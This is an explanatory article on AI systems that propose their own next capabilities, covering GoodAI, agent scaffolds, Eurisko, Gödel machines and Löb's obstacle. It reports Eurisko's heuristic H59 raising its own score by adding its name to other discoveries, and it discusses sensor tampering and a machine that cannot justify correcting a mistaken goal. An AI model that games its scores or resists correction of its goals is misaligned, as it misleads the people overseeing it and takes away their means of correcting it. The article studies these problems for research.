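# Self-generating roadmaps in AI systems: when a system proposes its own next capabilities

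## Who decides what an AI system will be able to do next

In AI development, a roadmap is an ordered plan of capabilities to add to a system. A capability is anything the system can do, such as measuring an image or remembering earlier attempts. People have nearly always drawn up these plans. They worked out what the system lacked, chose what to add and built it. A few researchers in the 1980s, and many more in 2025 and 2026, have built systems that do part of this work. Such a system reviews its failures, infers which ability is missing and proposes it. Some also write and test the new part. A self-generated roadmap is the sequence of capability changes that a system proposes from the record of its own work.

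### Roadmaps that people write

Developers ordinarily choose a system's next capabilities themselves, as the Prague AI company GoodAI did in its plan for general artificial intelligence. *GoodAI – R&D Roadmap – Preview*, by the company's founder, Marek Rosa (2015), describes how the team started from a "School for AI", a set of simple game environments that included Pong, Mastermind and a maze, and worked out which abilities an agent would need to do well in them. The team decided that a first-stage system should detect new or changed patterns, learn new things without erasing old ones, learn from a single example, and predict events on different time scales. They meant to put all of these abilities into one algorithm and test it before moving on. They left language, reasoning, curiosity and "goal alignment", Rosa's heading for safety and ethics, to later roadmaps.

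The software had no part in making this list. Rosa called the roadmap a working document and expected to revise it as experiments went on, so the system's failures could have changed the plan, but only after a person had examined them and drawn a conclusion. This arrangement lets outsiders read the plan before anyone builds anything, which is useful where regulators expect developers to plan changes in advance.

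Six years earlier, Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, had argued in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009) that hand-building of this sort was unlikely ever to produce general intelligence. Thórisson used "constructionist" for AI whose overall structure people design from the top down and program by hand. Manual labour limits how large and complex such a system can get. The system also cannot reorganise itself as it learns, because developers fix what each module does, how the modules connect and which data formats pass between them. It tends to break on inputs that its designers did not anticipate.

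Thórisson's evidence came largely from his own laboratory and its partners. He had worked on software for Honda's ASIMO robot and on an artificial radio host that learned to avoid interrupting people, and had spent about a decade using a design method meant to let such systems keep growing. He judged that the method improved on standard practice linearly at best, while obscure interactions between modules grew exponentially with size. He proposed "constructivist AI", in which systems generate their own code and their architectures largely manage their own growth. He did not want to abolish manual methods, but he thought a self-constructing system would need very small, transparent components, because larger ones take more intelligence to understand. The system would also need to compare its own state across months and years to check that it was growing according to some specification.

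Two systems from one researcher's circle are weak evidence for a claim about a whole field, as Thórisson partly conceded in a footnote. His case against hand-coding has still held up better than his proposal to build from small, transparent parts. The systems that now rewrite themselves depend on enormous trained models that are hard to interpret, which is almost the opposite of what he proposed. Even if people cannot design a large enough architecture by hand, it does not follow that a system will choose its own additions well. Thórisson held that any change to a skill needs a feedback loop to evaluate it, but he said little about what the loop should measure.

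### The parts of a present-day system

Most recent systems of this kind are agents. An agent is a foundation model together with the code that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A foundation model is a large trained model, such as a language model, on which developers can build many products. The layer around the model is called the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into prompts (the written instructions the model receives), memory, tools and control logic. Other researchers, including Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the same layer a harness.

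The division matters because an agent can change in either place. Changing the model means training it further, which changes its parameters. Changing the scaffold can be as simple as editing a file. Ren and colleagues describe changing the model as slower but more stable, and changing the scaffold as usually faster and easier to reverse. They also explain that self-modification has become practical because a language model can read a description of a problem and write a plausible change in ordinary code or prose. Earlier systems had to search through something like machine code or raw network weights, where almost every random change is useless.

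Developers commonly check whether a change helped by comparing versions of a system on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The score is only a stand-in for what people want. A system may raise its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, which is called objective hacking.

### From a failure to a new ability

Suppose an office uses an agent to file expense claims from photographs of receipts. A full cycle of self-directed change would have six steps.

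1. Noticing a failure. The accounts department sends back thirty claims in a month, and the agent logs each one.
2. Diagnosing it. Nearly all thirty are in foreign currencies, and the agent has been converting them at today's exchange rate instead of the rate on the day of purchase. It has a capability gap, meaning a missing or unreliable capability that one can infer from failures that recur.
3. Proposing a remedy. The agent describes a tool that would look up the rate for any past date. This description, which comes before the tool exists, is a proposal. The part of the system that turns a record of failures into proposals is the proposer.
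4. Building it. The agent writes the code.
5. Testing it. The agent processes last month's claims again, once with the tool and once without.
6. Adopting or rejecting it. The tool stays if wrong conversions fall by at least half and no claim that used to pass now fails. That condition is the adoption rule. If the head of accounts can also approve or refuse the change, he or she is a reviewer.

Next month, the system may have trouble with receipts that run over two pages and propose another capability to handle them. These successive proposals form a roadmap, even though nobody wrote down their order beforehand.

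The diagnosis is easy here because the example is simple. Liu and colleagues note that in working agents, a weakness may start in any component or in the interaction of several, and noisy records can prompt a change that misses the real limitation. *Recursively Self-Improving Electromagnetic Spectrum Agents* (2026) describes an agent that addresses this problem by looking for recurring failures and the conditions under which they occur, examining which components could be responsible, and consulting its record of earlier fixes, including the ones that failed. If several explanations remain plausible, the agent can pursue more than one and compare the resulting changes.

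A system does not have to perform all six steps. In the expense example, a programmer could build the tool from the agent's description, or the accounts department could diagnose the problem and leave the agent to write the code. Calling a system "self-improving" therefore conveys little. It is more useful to ask which of the six steps the system performs and which parts people keep fixed, such as the foundation model, the benchmark, the adoption rule or the list of files the agent may edit. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "loop closure" for the first half of this question, meaning how far the system itself generates tasks, obtains feedback, proposes and selects updates, and commits them without outside intervention.

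Researchers can vary how much the system decides. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for agents that improve other agents or themselves, has three settings. In the first, the system receives a named benchmark and feedback on its score. In the second, it receives only a broad capability goal and has to define a concrete problem and find its own evidence of progress. In the third, it also chooses the direction of improvement. All three settings end with an independent evaluation, so even in the third the system does not make the final judgment on whether it has improved.

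The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own scaffold, already picks its next feature by examining tasks it has failed. One researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. That may be roughly right for how companies build their largest models, but it is too strong as a general rule.

### Planning, practice and tuning

A self-generated roadmap differs from planning, though people easily confuse the two. An agent given a large task will often break it into parts, try one approach, and switch when that fails. The expense agent might decide to leave the illegible receipts until last. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) classes this as adaptation within a task, in which the agent revises its workflow in response to feedback without changing its underlying resources. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction. Revising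 an answer may improve it, but the system starts the next task with the same abilities unless the revision also changes something it will reuse.

Some systems choose their own training exercises, which comes closer to deciding what they will be able to do next. Absolute Zero generates reasoning problems and checks them by running code. R-Zero alternates between training a "Challenger", which sets problems, and a "Solver", which attempts them. Both produce lasting changes in the model, and no person picks the individual problems. But their designers had already decided that the model should get better at reasoning and how it would be trained. The line between choosing exercises and proposing capabilities can blur, because a system might invent exercises to fill a gap it had found in its own work, and the exercises would then carry out a proposal.

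Self-generated roadmaps can also be confused with tuning, in which a program searches for the best settings of another program. Developers have long used such searches. Neural architecture search, for example, tries out many layouts for a neural network within limits that people have set. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates a classification that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015, in which optimising within a fixed framework is "weak" self-improvement and runs into diminishing returns, while "strong" self-improvement improves the capacity to improve. A roadmap differs from tuning when people have not listed the options beforehand. A system that writes its proposals in plain language can propose an exchange-rate tool that nobody had listed, while a search over layouts can return only a layout. The difference is one of degree, since an agent that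 writes code is still limited by its programming language and permissions.

### Recursive self-improvement and its levels

Self-generated roadmaps come up most often in discussions of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. Some definitions are stricter than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as a process in which the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. No single program has to rewrite itself, and people, several agents and automated tests may all take part. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term for an AI that designs its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic said this had not happened yet.

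On either definition, a self-generated roadmap is one component of recursive self-improvement and can exist without the rest. The expense agent could propose a new tool every month for years without its proposer getting any better. A system could also get steadily better at making improvements while people chose every target. Authors do not always distinguish self-generated roadmaps from recursion, and *Vision in the Era of Agents* lists several methods that are called recursive self-improvement even though the mechanism that makes the updates never changes. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" also hide large differences in ambition and risk.

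In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a five-level scale in "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels. At Level 1, the AI carries out upgrades that humans designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and chooses the remedies. At Levels 3 and 4, it also chooses what to learn next and how to adapt once it is in use. At Level 5, it can rework the process by which it improves. The system therefore begins to set its own improvement goals at Level 2, though only by choosing which weaknesses to fix and how.

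The researchers sorted 491 existing papers by these levels and put 75.4% of them at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% at Level 5. A paper's level reflects what its system attempts and doesn't show that the system succeeded. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, makes this point about the scale, treating a system's autonomy as separate from the strength of the evidence that it improves. The Rundown AI notes that even at Level 5, people may still set objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto a release.

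Another five-level scale puts the threshold much higher. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open foundation model for mathematics and search, uses the scale to grade how far AI ran the project's research and development. An AI identifies research objectives only at Level 5. At Level 4, it plans and experiments within objectives that people define. The two scales are compatible, because choosing which fault to repair is a smaller decision than choosing what the work is for. The expense agent chooses a fault to repair every month but never decides what its work is for. *ZGCM-1* places no part of the project at Level 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached Level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm stayed at Level 2.

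## Eurisko: a program that proposed its own rules of thumb

Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University, tried to improve the rules it used to make improvements. This is Level 5 on the Chinese researchers' 2026 scale. The rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb, giving informal advice about what is worth trying, which often helps but guarantees nothing. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), Lenat called them "compiled hindsight". People form such rules by looking back over what worked, and Lenat wanted a program to do the same with the records of its own work.

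### Why AM ran dry

Eurisko grew out of the failure of AM, Lenat's doctoral project, which explored elementary mathematics. AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and about 250 heuristics. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that within an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar ideas, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. After AM derived the idea of a divisor, a heuristic for examining extreme cases led it to the numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes.

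After about 200 discoveries, the quality of AM's work collapsed, and it began defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to under 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) by George Johnson, a journalist who interviewed Lenat. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets gave poor guidance about numbers. He added some new ones by hand, and the share rose slightly. Because a program can also store and study heuristics, he tried letting the program discover new ones the way it had discovered primes. "Time after time, the results were terrible," Lenat recalled in *EURISKO* (1983).

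He eventually traced the trouble to the way AM stored its ideas. AM wrote each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with mathematical roots. Its definition of a set of sets was a few lines of code that checked that a thing was a set and that everything in it was also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. Nearly blind edits to short Lisp programs therefore often produced good mathematics. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew to half a page and the same edits mostly produced rubbish. Heuristics had this problem from the start, because the condition or action of a single one could fill more than a page.

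Lenat addressed this by splitting the heuristics into small labelled pieces. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so he made printing a separate piece. Over six years the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits to heuristics began to produce usable ones.

### Units, agendas and new kinds of slot

Eurisko stored every idea as a record with named slots, which programmers call a frame and Lenat called a unit. The unit for an energy gun in a war game had slots for its class, the damage it did and the creator of the record. Two more slots held scores between 0 and 1000. "Worth" measured how useful the gun was to a ship. Eurisko cut it from 500 to 100 after simulated battles in which armour made ships immune to such guns. "MyWorth" measured how useful the record had been to the program itself. It dropped from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had spent time comparing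 the gun with other weapons and gained little from it.

Within each broad topic, Eurisko chose what to work on from an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. Before starting the top task, it re-evaluated those reasons in case they were out of date. It then collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept, or to more general concepts, and ran the ones that applied. Afterwards it recorded the results and the time and memory it had used. If the task had failed, Eurisko put it back on the agenda. When a heuristic could suggest why it had failed, Eurisko also added new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

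Each heuristic was also a unit, with its own slots, scores and record of use. Lenat did not separate rules about guns or numbers from rules about other rules, so any heuristic could examine and alter any other.

Eurisko could also change its set of slots. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, described a cycle of gathering examples, noticing patterns, testing hypotheses and defining new concepts. His experience with AM led him to add two rarer steps, making new heuristics and changing the representation. One heuristic for changing the representation looked for slots with at least three times the average number of entries. When Eurisko turned to designing computer chips, its "Parts" slot, which had held very few entries, filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds. The heuristic proposed splitting the slot, other heuristics looked for natural groupings, and Eurisko replaced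 "Parts" with separate slots for gates, wires, doped regions and so on. Heuristics could then refer to a chip's gates without searching through its other parts.

This happened rarely, though Lenat thought it was one of the most important things the program could do in the long run. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable heuristics and seven were useful kinds of slot. None of the eleven heuristics was both powerful and specific to the mathematics Eurisko was studying. Lenat attributed this partly to how thoroughly people had already explored the subject.

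### How one heuristic led to another

Lenat closely followed the case of one heuristic, H12, which had a long record of successful use. Another heuristic was to generalise anything with such a record, so Eurisko added the task of generalising H12 to its agenda and eventually reached it.

Like other heuristics, H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower test for whether it really was. The quick test consisted of several conditions joined by AND. A third heuristic proposed replacing AND with OR, so that any one condition would be enough. Eurisko built the new version, H12′, and tried it. H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 had, but it was actually relevant no more often, and the quick test ran no faster, so Eurisko deleted H12′.

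Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's condition, another was never to generalise the quick test, and a third was never to change the main connecting word in any slot. Most such rules would be wrong or too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The first rule and a variant of the second were kept permanently.

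This example includes all six steps of the cycle, though unusually the cycle began with a success rather than a fault in H12. The program learned from the failure of its own proposed improvement, and the lasting result was a restriction on future proposals. The last step is the weak point because Lenat does not say whether rules were kept based on the performance records alone, and elsewhere he describes deleting rules himself.

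### The Traveller fleets

Lenat's best-known test of Eurisko was a tournament of the war game Traveller. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under rules that ran to more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could hold up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every combination. Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts by hand, supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, and had the program fight simulated battles.

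After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these against the records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built fleets that followed one and broke the others, then had them fight each other. The surviving rules limited which designs it tried next. One of them was to choose a nearly, but not quite, extreme solution in almost every design decision.

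The fleet that emerged after some 10,000 battles had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It also had one tiny ship that ordinary enemies could not hit. Eurisko had found that design by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet round after round. Most human entrants fielded about 20 big ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko won the 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California. In a typical battle there, it lost 50 ships while destroying all 20 of the enemy's, and several opponents resigned early.

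The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Among other things, they banned the repair of damaged ships, the practice that had made the tiny ship so valuable. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. Many of Eurisko's specific designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still held, and it won again with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time.

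The second win is better evidence than the first because it shows that Eurisko had stored something it could reuse when the problem changed. However, Lenat openly said that the program had found loopholes in the game's rules and learned very little about naval warfare. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 aboard and did no harm. This was a success for Lenat, who wanted to win the tournament, but it would have been objective hacking if he had wanted advice on building ships.

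Lenat's impression, which he did not base on any measurement, was that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40%. He wrote that "neither party could have won alone". The program ran overnight, for 1,300 hours of computing in all. Each morning he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, while he recognised the significance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. The program thus made the proposals, but Lenat held much of the power to adopt or reject them, and he used it about every twelve hours of running time.

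### The heuristic that took credit

Eurisko rewarded heuristics for the discoveries they made, and one of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not at first see what it was doing so well. When he monitored it, he found that it did nothing useful. Whenever a highly valued conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and the scoring system raised its Worth.

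This is a very clear case of objective hacking, decades before the Darwin Gödel Machine and other modern agents showed it. It happened without anyone training the program to deceive. Eurisko produced many variants of its rules and kept those with high scores, so a rule that raised its own score had an advantage over rules that did useful work. Lenat found H59 by asking how it got its excellent score. Checking the scores alone would not have exposed it.

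Preventing a repeat was hard because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard written in it. Lenat settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He had originally made the program's control procedure editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but every attempt had ended in bugs. Protected code can stop a heuristic from forging its record, but not from earning a high score, as the 101-man crews did, by legitimate means the designer did not foresee.

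One fault corrected itself without this remedy. Eurisko had created another heuristic to eliminate all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

### How much the program contributed

Lenat largely agreed with the objection that he had built much of Eurisko's inventiveness into its notation. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) gives representation a crucial role in discovery, because a small change in how the program writes an idea has to produce a meaningful change in the idea. Eurisko added some slots to its notation, but people had devised much of the scheme. It succeeded in editing its own Lisp functions only when people had already divided them into slots. Systems built on language models depend much less on a notation of this kind.

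Ken Haase, who rebuilt Eurisko at MIT as a program named Cyrano, thought this explanation correct but incomplete. Haase (1986) pointed out in *Discovery Systems* that AM's first definition of multiplication was one edit away from its starting point, and that an exhaustive search would have found it. He gave more credit to the way AM turned its results into new concepts it could build on. But at the most important of these steps, AM had produced only lists of identical symbols, one list for each size. Lenat recognised the lists as numbers and gave them that name. Haase (1987), in a second paper also titled *Discovery Systems*, argued that this supplied a connection the program had not made. The heuristic responsible for this step could not work on its own output, and AM never used it again.

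Other critics complained that nobody could tell which ingredient mattered. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as their example of impressive AI work whose techniques remain obscure. In *Lenat's AM program*, Tom Dietterich (1987) counted three successive explanations from Lenat: first the heuristics, then the representation, and finally the lack of an enormous stock of common knowledge. No one had tested any of them rigorously. Dietterich suspected that useful concepts lay close together in elementary mathematics, citing a program by a student, Weimin Shen, that had rediscovered many of AM's concepts by brute force.

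Shen's result weakens the case for AM more than the case for Eurisko, because brute force could not have searched the Traveller designs. In another experiment, Lenat reported that simulated animals hardly evolved under random mutation but evolved quickly when heuristics guided the changes, though he gave no figures. Neither finding shows how much Eurisko's results depended on Lenat's own judgement. Testing that would take a run in which Eurisko kept or discarded its heuristics without anyone removing some each morning, and Lenat reported no such run for Traveller. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, judged that AM and Eurisko had come closest among early programs to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but that both had stopped making progress.

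For decades outsiders could not try the experiment, because Lenat did not release Eurisko's code and later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, after his death, enthusiasts found the files for AM and Eurisko, and some for Traveller, in a public archive of old Stanford computer files, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. A programmer then got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat had written it for. seveno4's instructions in *EURISKO*, a public code repository, explain how to compile and start the program but don't mention any repeat of the Traveller work.

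## The Gödel machine: changing only what can be proved better

Eurisko kept heuristics based on their scores, which H59 inflated, and on Lenat's approval. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a stricter rule for adopting changes. His machine may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has found a mathematical proof that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The paper sets out a mathematical design and reports no working machine.

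### A program and a proof searcher

The machine starts with two programs. One acts on the world, reading inputs and producing outputs, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites and for proofs that they would help. The machine has a single lifetime, divided into numbered time steps. Its utility function, the formula for what it should maximise, is typically the expected total reward from now until the end of that lifetime. Designers can choose another formula, such as worst-case reward.

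The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Some describe the hardware, such as how a certain counter goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. Others define costs and rewards. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits both equal 1. The environment axioms may describe the machine's surroundings completely or only narrow down the possibilities. The rest cover ordinary mathematics and probability, the utility function and the machine's own initial code. A program can contain a full description of itself because it can be written to print its own text.

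The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory contains at a given time. The last operation lets the machine use experience, because an observation counts as a theorem without any derivation. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

To find proofs, the searcher runs short programs that generate them. Longer programs get a smaller share of the time, and if no proof turns up, the searcher starts again with more total time. This method will eventually find any proof that such a program can produce, but it can be very slow. If the programming language has ten instructions and the right program is twenty instructions long, the search can take about a hundred billion billion times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber responds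 that the searcher is part of the software the machine can rewrite, so an early rewrite could make it faster.

The proof searcher tries rewrites in a systematic order whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas the expense agent proposed its tool because claims had come back. People choose the axioms and the utility function. The machine then proposes, builds and adopts changes without a reviewer, using a proof instead of a test.

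### The rule for switching

Schmidhuber calls the candidate program "switchprog". The machine starts it only when the searcher has proved a statement of this form, which he calls a target theorem:

*expected utility of starting switchprog at time t > expected utility of not starting it at time t and continuing to search*

The time *t* lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If too little time remains, the machine does not switch. After a switch, the new program may overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock. Unlike Eurisko, a Gödel machine has no protected core of code. It can change even its proof searcher and adoption rule if a proof under the present rule supports the change.

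The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of waiting, which includes any better rewrite the machine might find later if it continues searching. A proof that switching now is better therefore takes every later alternative into account. Schmidhuber's theorem calls any switch "globally optimal" in this sense. The new program may not be the best possible one, but switching to it has a higher expected value than waiting for whatever this particular searcher would have found.

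The theorem assumes that designers can write the utility function as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. Consistency is too weak an assumption, because consistent axioms can still describe the computer incorrectly. The machine could then validly prove from them that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### A rewrite worked through

Suppose a Gödel machine sorts parcels and earns one point for each parcel it puts in the right bin. It has 10,000 steps left, its routine takes 10 steps per parcel, and parcels are always waiting. If nothing changes, it will sort 1,000 more. The searcher finds a routine that takes 5 steps per parcel. Installing it would use 100 steps, leaving 9,900, which is enough for 1,980 parcels.

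To prove that the switch is worthwhile, the searcher must show that the new routine picks the right bin as reliably as the old one. It must also derive from the hardware axioms that the routine never takes more than 5 steps, and that installing it takes at most 100 steps and damages nothing else. It also needs an environment axiom about the supply of parcels. If only one parcel arrives every 20 steps, the old routine already keeps up and the new one brings no extra reward, so the target theorem is false. Schmidhuber also offers a looser rule, under which the machine may switch if it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

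The comparison with waiting adds another condition. Suppose that after 4,000 more steps the searcher would find a routine that takes just 2 steps. A machine that waited for it would sort 400 parcels in the meantime and 2,950 afterwards, or 3,350 in all. If a rewrite installed the 5-step routine and shut down the search, the machine would sort only 1,980, so that rewrite would be a mistake. If the rewrite left the search running, the machine would sort 780 parcels before finding the better routine and 2,950 after it, or 3,730 in all. The searcher does not have to foresee the 2-step routine to justify this rewrite. It only has to prove that switching now leaves later discoveries just as available. Schmidhuber notes more generally that a proof only has to establish which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either.

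### Improvements without proofs, and proofs of the wrong thing

Such proofs are easiest where the environment is simple and the axioms describe it fully. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. The machine starts with a very general method, devised by Marcus Hutter, that requires an immense set-up before it does anything. With the right axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

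Learning systems rarely work in a world like that. Whether a coding agent will do better after a change to its prompt depends on how a huge trained model responds to tasks that nobody has written yet, and no one has axioms for that. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, either because no proof exists or because finding one would take too much time or memory. He adds that in the absence of a proof "humans cannot do much either", but engineers constantly improve software about which they can prove almost nothing, by testing new versions. A better theorem prover would speed up the search for proofs, but it would not supply the true description of future tasks that those proofs require.

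Schmidhuber responds to the worry about uncertainty by adding the axioms of probability. He points out that researchers have proved many theorems about learning in unpredictable environments. The machine can prove that a change raises *expected* reward, but that expectation depends on which environments the axioms allow and how probable the axioms make each one. The difficulty is then in choosing the right assumptions rather than in finding the proof.

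A second weakness is that the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better by the standard of the current one. Schmidhuber presents this as protection against a rewrite that introduces a bogus goal with easy rewards, which it is, but it equally protects a mistaken goal. If the designers later notice that they wrote the wrong utility function, the machine will generally have no proof that correcting it is useful, because the correction is a loss by the old function.

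In the axiom that adds 3 to the reward when two input bits equal 1, the designers may have meant those bits to signal a job well done. If the machine can prove that tampering with a sensor sets the bits more often than doing the job, tampering satisfies the rule. Schmidhuber describes "uninteresting environments" where endlessly repeating one pleasurable action brings the most reward, and where the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A utility function that counted only real discoveries would have kept out H59, but requiring proof would not have kept out Eurisko's 101-man crews if the stated goal was to win the tournament.

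### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. He thinks it may be simple to show that the gain outweighs the negligible resources the rewrite uses. Unlike faster parcel sorting, which earns points directly, faster proof search helps only if it leads to good rewrites. The machine therefore seems to need a proof that its later proofs will be reliable, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to proving this.

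*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines trust between proof systems. One system trusts another about a statement if it can prove "if the other system proves this statement, then the statement is true". Löb showed that a system can trust *itself* only about statements it can already prove, for which it does not need that trust.

Suppose a system can prove "if I can prove that the bridge is safe, then the bridge is safe". Let L be a sentence that amounts to "if I can prove L, then the bridge is safe". If L had a proof, the system could check it and so prove that L is provable. Combined with L, this would give a proof that the bridge is safe, and by the opening assumption the bridge would then be safe. This reasoning shows that if L is provable, the bridge is safe, which is exactly L. So the system has proved L, and from L it obtains a proof that the bridge is safe, even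 though no one has inspected the bridge.

The same steps work for "0 = 1", so if a system assumes that whatever it can prove is true, it can prove every statement, including the false ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modification in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They considered an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and that is considering handing over to a successor built on the same principle. If the successor is more capable, the first agent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms. Its argument is that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal. If both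 use the same proof system, the middle step is the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out. "Tiling" refers to the hope that a desirable property will repeat from each version of an agent to the next, like tiles across a floor.

The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. That successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation would lose reasoning power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the problem as part of a broader one about delegation, in which an agent must make sure that a more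 intelligent successor will still pursue the agent's goals.

None of this refutes Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. He proved it from outside the machine, assuming that the machine's axioms are consistent. Another of Gödel's results implies that the machine cannot prove this itself unless its axioms are inconsistent. It may therefore reject rewrites of its proof searcher that an outside mathematician would approve. Adding an axiom stating that everything the machine proves is true would be much worse, since the machine could then prove that any rewrite was useful.

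### Ways around the obstacle

One reply is to limit what the machine may change. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first keeps control of what happens. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting some of the source code off limits, much as Lenat did with Eurisko, but the protected part would then never improve.

Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid the contradiction. These replacements make it possible to describe a self-examining agent coherently, but they don't by themselves show that a particular rewrite would serve the agent's goals.

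The most developed reply uses probability instead of proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that treats its beliefs about mathematics as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50%. The reasoner is called a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If a series of theorems is easy to generate, a logical inductor learns to give them prices that approach $1, even if proving them takes far longer.

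For such a reasoner, a natural form of self-trust would be to assign a statement a probability of at least about 90% now if it learns that its later probability for that statement will be above 90%. Even this fails for the statement "my later probability for this statement will be below 90%", because a reasoner that learns the later figure will be above 90% can see that the statement is false. The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues avoids this problem by letting the reasoner learn only roughly where its later probability will lie. Under that condition, self-trust holds more and more closely over time. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on which theirs draws, contains the proof.

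The drawbacks, which they acknowledge, are large. Their logical inductor uses computing resources inefficiently and does not choose actions, or even what to think about. Its guarantees hold in the long run, with weak limits on how long that takes, so they are little help to a machine deciding today whether to make a change it cannot undo.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their later selves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up that question for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action one would have wanted to commit to before knowing the situation. The paper proves that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

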